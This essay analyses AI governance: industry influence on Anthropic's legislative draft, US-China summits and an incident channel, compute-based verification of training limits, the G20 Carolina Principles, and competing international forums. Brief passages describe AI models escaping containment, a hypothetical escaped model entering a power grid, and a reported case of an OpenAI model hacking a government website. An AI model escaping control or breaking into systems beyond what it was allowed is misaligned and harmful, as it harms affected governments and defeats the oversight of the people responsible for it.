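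Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected Anthropic's June proposal to revive the accusation that such rules are meant to keep out newcomers. But the proposal would apply only to companies that earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research, probably five at most. SB 53 likewise reserves its fullest duties for large companies. Rules meant to keep out newcomers would not exempt them. The leaked draft is a partial exception, because its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would give more developers at least some duties.

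The second accusation fits more of the evidence. California's legislation lost its ban on releasing dangerous models, its shutdown requirement and its audits, and each change favoured the largest developers. But these changes do not prove capture. Legislators may have learned that a provision would not work, or accepted a weaker law to avoid another veto like that of SB 1047, which had stronger terms.

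A better test is whether a change needed the companies' knowledge and whether people with no stake in the outcome would also have made it. One provision of the European code passes this test fairly well. It lets a developer skip outside evaluation of a model that is no riskier than one already assessed, which saves work that would teach regulators little. But much depends on who checks that the two models are comparable.

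Some provisions in Anthropic's draft require technical knowledge of AI, and others don't. Hashim, one of the draft's harshest critics, thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act's treatment of company security, models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research. Developers know more about these subjects than a congressional office does. The most criticised provisions cover who may stop a model, what a judge must consider and whether Commerce can set standards later. A lawyer could write these without knowing how a model works, and they favour Anthropic.

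Legislators could ask developers for help with tests and security while giving them little say over evaluators, courts and amendments. They could also publish the drafts that developers send them. Anthropic's draft, for example, had circulated privately for some time, and the company did not promise to rewrite the section on state laws until outsiders had read it.

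## How do rival states agree on AI rules, and in which forum?

An AI rule binds the United States or China only if that country's government consents, whereas a legislature can impose a rule on a company that objects to it. If talks fail, each country keeps its own AI programme. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk regularly about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit what either may build.

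### What Trump and Xi settled

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington that September and in Shenzhen that November.

The Beijing summit produced new channels for consultation, but the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how useful the channels would be. A more hopeful commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue.

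The Washington summit went further, with the two sides agreeing to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House and the Chinese State Council recorded this agreement in almost identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. Both texts are clear that the two sides agreed to create the channel, although Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, describes it as something they would only discuss. Mills is right that nothing binding came out of the meeting. Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

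The two texts differ in one respect: the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. Letting each government publish its own wording removed a small obstacle to agreement, but it could cause trouble later if one side thinks the channel covers only the most advanced systems and the other thinks it covers all AI systems.

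AI was also part of a larger negotiation. Officials discussed it during trade consultations just before the summit (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)), and the leaders agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications at the same time (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Combining subjects lets one side give way on AI in return for something else, such as lower tariffs, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks.

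In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out what he expected from the next round. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that under his plans, the US and China would share methods for testing models and create a direct channel for alerts. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the plans included no commitment to slow AI development.

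After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This covers far more decisions than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons but is much vaguer. "Involved" could describe an officer who approves each target or, arguably, one who only switches the system on. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which could mean almost anything. It adds that the United States had tightened restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting.

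### Why a warning is easier than a limit

A duty to warn burdens rival states less than a limit on AI training, which constrains each of them every day and the leader most. States have to act on a duty to warn only when something goes wrong. The duty doesn't change the balance of power, so each side has little reason to worry that the other will gain more from it, and neither has to admit inspectors.

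A state may also want to warn a rival out of self-interest. Suppose one of its models escapes from a test and enters the rival's power grid. If the state stays silent, the rival may mistake the intrusion for an attack and retaliate. Admitting the escape would do the state 3 units of harm through embarrassment and lost secrets, while retaliation would do 50. If the rival is sure to believe a warning, the state should send one when it puts the chance of retaliation under silence above 6 per cent.

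A rival may not believe a hotline warning that an attack by an escaped AI model was an accident, because a government that had attacked on purpose could say the same. If the rival believes only half of such warnings, the chance of retaliation has to exceed 12 per cent before sending one is worthwhile. A hotline therefore works better if the rival can check some of what it hears, for example by examining the escaped model's logs.

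The channel still lacks the details it needs to work. The day before the Shenzhen gathering opened, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what counts as a reportable incident, or what should happen after an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that without shared criteria a technical failure could still look like an attack. A two-country channel would also not cover some incidents. When an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government website, an alert from Washington to Beijing would not have helped Australia.

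Cold War experience suggests that rival states can agree to warn each other long before they agree to limit their weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and their first limits on missile numbers followed in 1972. But the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which needed no inspectors, came less than two months after the hotline. The other limits took longer partly because they were difficult to check.

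A communication channel also works only if both governments are willing to use it. The American and Chinese defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A government might likewise decline a call after an AI incident that embarrassed it.

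### What inspectors would have to see

Limits on AI development are harder to agree on than limits on missiles, partly because compliance is harder to verify. A model is a file, and states cannot observe its training by satellite the way they can count missile silos. Most proposals therefore focus on the computing hardware, which is large, expensive and made by few companies.

Suppose a rule bans training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. Suppose also that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs at 40 per cent of that capacity during training, and needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

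| Chips used | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 14 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |

A developer who wants to train a model quickly needs a site that draws as much electricity as a town, which a rival's intelligence service would probably notice. A small hidden site would take too long to be useful. This tradeoff helps the verifier only while the computing threshold still identifies dangerous models. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same abilities to a tenth, 1,000 chips could train such a model in 289 days, so negotiators would need a procedure for lowering the threshold.

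After finding a data centre, inspectors would still have to establish whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions, since the same chips can do both. They would also have to check whether the developer has declared all its chips, and whether the model it released is the one that passed the safety test. They would have to do this without copying the model, because that is what each side most wants to protect.

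In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a developer's account of how it trained a model. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model during training, and the developer would record the steps between them. Inspectors would repeat a random sample of those steps to see whether they led to the next snapshot. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of the record, rechecking 60 random steps would expose it about 95 per cent of the time. The method does not cover chips that the developer never declared.

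In a 2025 report, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to oversee sites with thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually verify compliance by combining these methods, but that this still required much research.

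Combining several methods of detecting violations works much better when the methods fail independently of one another. Suppose a state gains 4 from a secret training run if it goes undetected and loses 6 if its rival catches it. The chance of detection must then exceed 40 per cent to deter the state. A single method that catches one violation in five is too weak. Three such methods catch 49 per cent of violations if they are independent, and six catch 74 per cent. If one trick defeats all six, the detection rate falls back to 20 per cent or less.

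The parties also have to trust the equipment. In late 2025 Nvidia, whose chips dominate AI training, developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to exchange signals with a server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Americans who worry about chip smuggling see this as a way to detect it. But in July 2025 Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors. Either side may see monitoring equipment designed by the other as a tool for spying, as Khrushchev saw on-site inspection.

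Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder even these. Joint work on verification equipment might suit this approach, since neither side would give up any AI capability by taking part and both would learn whether compliance with a limit could be checked.

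### Why the G20 could agree

Three weeks before the Washington summit, the United States and China both endorsed a text on new technologies. Ministers from the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September and adopted *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) and a longer ministerial statement (G20, 2026). The principles are non-binding, and G20 leaders are due to consider them at a summit in Florida in December.

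The Carolina Principles contain 24 aims, most of them about research, funding, testing and adoption, and do not mention AI. Each group of aims begins with "We aim to". Under the principles, governments should use existing rules for each sector "where appropriate" and write new ones only to fill gaps. Members should apply them "in a flexible manner", develop their own policies and preserve their national sovereignty, and nobody is assigned to check what members do.

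The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a text. Suppose a text lists 24 aims, and each of 20 members has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given aim unacceptable. If these objections are independent and nobody trades one for another, every member will accept all 24 aims less than 1 per cent of the time. If softer wording cuts the chance of each objection to 0.1 per cent, that rises to 62 per cent. Negotiators who need a result by a fixed date will therefore usually soften the wording.

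Some evidence suggests this happened. On 1 September, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. After the meeting, The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) said the principles included this request, but the adopted text does not. A member that wants a new AI regulator can argue that it is filling a gap.

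Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, pitched the principles partly on how little they would require of governments. He told the opening session that adopting them would not mean harmonising laws or standardising regulators (Gökkoyun (2026), in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*). Afterwards he said they could work "within any legal system", according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

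China's case shows how a government could sign the ministerial statement without changing its position. At the same meeting, its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, backed the United Nations as the main channel for setting AI standards and called for a global system that is open, fair and non-discriminatory (Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026)). The statement applies those three adjectives to market competition and does not mention the United Nations. It allows for "engagement in international discussions", which China can pursue in any forum it chooses. That same week, an account linked to Chinese state television had accused the United States of trying to use safety boundaries to control the technology.

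The principles agreed at the G20 Innovation Ministerial leave out the harder subjects, with no tests for dangerous models, no duty to report accidents and no limits. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the result "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission told Bloomberg that agreement among so many countries was not easy, and that governments also needed to prepare together for attacks by rogue AI models. Companies will still face different national rules on privacy, cybersecurity and model safety, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*.

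The Carolina Principles probably matter more as a precedent for light regulation than as an agreement between rivals. A finance ministry that opposes a new AI agency at home can now cite them, and drafters elsewhere may copy them. This would favour the United States, which proposed the text and hosted the meeting. Elon Musk, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman attended and supported its approach.

### The competing forums

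Several other bodies want a part in setting AI rules. They differ most in who may join and in what a decision requires.

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Legal force | Role of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Both must consent | None so far | No formal role announced |
| G20 | 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union | Consensus | None | Executives attend as guests |
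| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members | Co-chairs summarise the discussion | None | Take part alongside governments |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, whom the General Assembly appoints | Experts write reports that may not prescribe policy | None | No seats for companies; experts serve as individuals |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Countries that accept China's invitation | Left to the founders in China's 2025 proposal | Also left to the founders | Also left to the founders |
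| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it, and the European Union | Amendments need every party's acceptance | Binding | Observers during drafting; each party chooses how to cover private firms |
| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Each decides whether to endorse the declaration | None | Attend, and sometimes make their own commitments |

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel by consensus in August 2025. The resolution gave them modest tasks. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and the Panel summarises evidence once a year, somewhat as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. A majority can thus set up a body over the objections of the leading AI power, but it cannot make that country's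 companies share data with the body.

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025 and suggested the city as its headquarters. China presents it as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries. The offer appeals to governments with few advanced chips and little influence over American companies. China said it would work out the arrangements with countries willing to join, so the first members would help set the organization's voting rules.

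The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Its 46 members negotiated the AI convention with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan but not China, and opened it for signature in September 2024. The convention is the only entry in the table that binds its parties in international law, and it requires them to make sure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Negotiators accepted exceptions to get a binding agreement. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Each party can apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or deal with companies by other means.

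The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, where both the United States and China signed the declaration. In Paris in February 2025, China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later, more than 80 governments and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi. Each host chooses the guests and the subject, which makes the summits flexible but also means that a promise made at one may not be on the agenda at the next.

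### Forum shopping

Parties that can choose among forums tend to pick the one likely to give them the best result, a practice political scientists call forum shopping. The standard example is intellectual property. Until the 1980s, countries negotiated over patents and copyright mainly in the World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency where developing countries could block stricter rules. The United States and other rich countries then moved the subject into the Uruguay Round of trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in exchange for stricter rules, or threaten to withhold it. The resulting 1994 agreement gave them much of what they had failed to get in the UN agency.

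Supporters of strict rules have used the same tactic. In the 1990s, talks on banning anti-personnel landmines stalled in forums that required consensus, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban elsewhere. They finished the treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The countries that joined could still remove many mines, whereas an AI treaty without the United States and China, where the most powerful models are trained, would achieve much less.

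A forum's decision rules make it easy to predict which states will favour it for AI. China gains from the United Nations, where developing countries have most of the votes and many of them want access to AI. The United States gains from bilateral talks, or from the G20 when it holds the chair. In September 2025 the US official Michael Kratsios told the United Nations that his government rejected centralised international control of AI. European governments favour the Council of Europe, where they can write rules that resemble their own.

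Two rival powers might each stay in their own forum even if sharing one would give them a higher combined payoff. In an invented example, the United States gets 6 and China gets 4 if both use the American forum, and the reverse if both use the Chinese one. If each meets only its own allies, each gets 4.5. Sharing a forum gives a total of 10 instead of 9, but neither power will join the other's forum, because it would get 4 there and 4.5 with its allies. They could agree on a forum that gave each of them 5.

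If meeting separately were worth only 3 to each power, both would accept the other's forum if they had to, and the question would be who gave way first. Building up a rival forum is therefore useful to a power even if the forum achieves little, because it improves what that power gets if the two fail to agree. China's new organisation may serve partly to make the United States offer more elsewhere. The American vote against the UN panel could be meant to make that forum worth less to China.

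### Why founders write the rules for themselves

The countries that create an institution can write their advantages into its charter. The International Monetary Fund requires 85 per cent of votes for its most important decisions, and the United States holds more than 15 per cent, so it can block them alone. China can do the same for some decisions in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which it founded in 2016, because they need three-quarters of the votes and China has just over a quarter. Countries that did not help negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention can join only if every existing party consents to inviting them.

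The closest model for AI is the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves places on the agency's governing board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. A similar clause in an AI body's statute would give the leading AI powers a strong position from the start, and they may refuse to join otherwise. The clause is also more flexible than a list of named countries, because the places can pass to others as the technology spreads.

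Founders also have power over countries that would have preferred no institution. Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that a group that goes ahead without the others can change what they get by staying out. Suppose a country has a payoff of 5 when there is no AI organisation. If its trading partners form one and accept only models certified by the organisation, the country gets 2 by staying out and 3 by joining. It will join, although it was better off before. Moe's objection to theories of mutual gain applies here, because the founders set the options the country chose between.

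Latecomers have some protection. If the founders ask for too much, others may refuse to join, and an organisation with few members can certify little. The founders' advantage is probably largest when they control something that others need immediately, such as chips or access to the best models.

### Could other states mediate or certify?

If two rivals will meet only on equal terms, a third country may be able to arrange such a meeting. Algeria brokered the 1981 agreement between the United States and Iran that freed the American hostages. In 2025, Singapore brought together researchers from the United States, China and other countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Switzerland, which represents countries that have broken off relations with each other, is to host the next AI summit.

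A mediator needs little technical knowledge to carry messages and suggest compromises. Persuading one side of something about the other is harder, and neutrality may be a handicap. In a 2003 model, Andrew Kydd considered a mediator who tells one party that its opponent would rather fight than concede any more. A mediator who only wanted peace would say this whether or not it was true, so the party learns nothing from it. A mediator who favours that party would not ask it to concede unnecessarily, so its warning is more believable. On this reasoning, Britain might be better than Switzerland at convincing Washington that China will not accept a certain clause, and Beijing might do better to send that message through Washington's friends than through its own.

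To certify compliance, rival states need a certifier whose findings both sides accept, about themselves as well as each other. Starting in 2007, non-nuclear Norway and nuclear-armed Britain developed equipment that could confirm that an object was a warhead without showing inspectors its design, and practised with it in mock inspections. AI certifiers would likewise need to confirm facts about a model without learning how it works. Norway's role suggests that countries without the technology can help design the checks.

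Such countries may find it difficult to stay independent. The Netherlands and Japan make equipment essential for producing advanced chips, so their sales records would be valuable to any inspectorate. But both joined American restrictions on sales to China, so Chinese officials may not consider them neutral. Countries outside the two leading powers also depend on others for access to the models. In June 2026 the United States temporarily barred foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which affected close allies in Europe, as The Star reported. A certifier could not do its job if one of the parties could cut off its access. An agreement would have to guarantee access in advance, and preferably give the certifier its own computers and staff.

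A trusted certifier can't make rivals want an agreement. In 1986 six countries, including Sweden, Mexico and India, offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests, but the United States kept testing, so there was no joint halt to monitor. Third countries are probably most useful before an agreement, when they can develop methods and train inspectors, and again once the rivals want one. Between those stages they have little influence unless they control something both rivals need.

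### One institution or several?

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, a 2020 paper by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, compares a single global body with the current set of separate forums. A single body could acquire real authority and would leave fewer opportunities for forum shopping. It would also be cheaper to attend, which matters for small countries that cannot send experts to several sets of meetings. But it would take a long time to create and might be hard to change. It would also have to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak rules that most do.

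The theory of institutional bargaining gives another reason to doubt that states can agree on a central body. If every member must consent to every part of a broad charter, one dispute can hold up everything else, as the G20 calculation illustrates. With separate forums, governments can agree on alerts without first settling human rights, and on a testing standard without first settling either.

Whether one forum or several would work better depends largely on the job. Suppose each forum independently has a 60 per cent chance of doing its job well. If three forums look for signs of a new danger, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one will do it well, and one timely warning may be enough. If the job is to limit dangerous training and each forum covers a different group of countries, all three must succeed, because a developer can move to whichever group has the weakest enforcement.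 The chance that all three succeed is 22 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a single forum that covered everyone.

Duplicate forums are therefore useful for research, warnings and experiments with testing. Limits need a common set of rules, but only among the countries whose violations would matter. There are few such countries now, so a small agreement is more practical than it would be for carbon dioxide. But a small agreement can look like a cartel to everyone else, and its members would eventually need other countries' help to keep chips and data centres from moving beyond its reach.

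Governments have drafted rules in a small group and then negotiated them in a larger forum before. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented separate but identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to an 18-nation disarmament committee. Countries without nuclear weapons then obtained changes, including a stronger guarantee of access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament in good faith. The treaty left inspection to the existing International Atomic Energy Agency. It took effect in 1970, but China and France, both nuclear powers, did not join until 1992.
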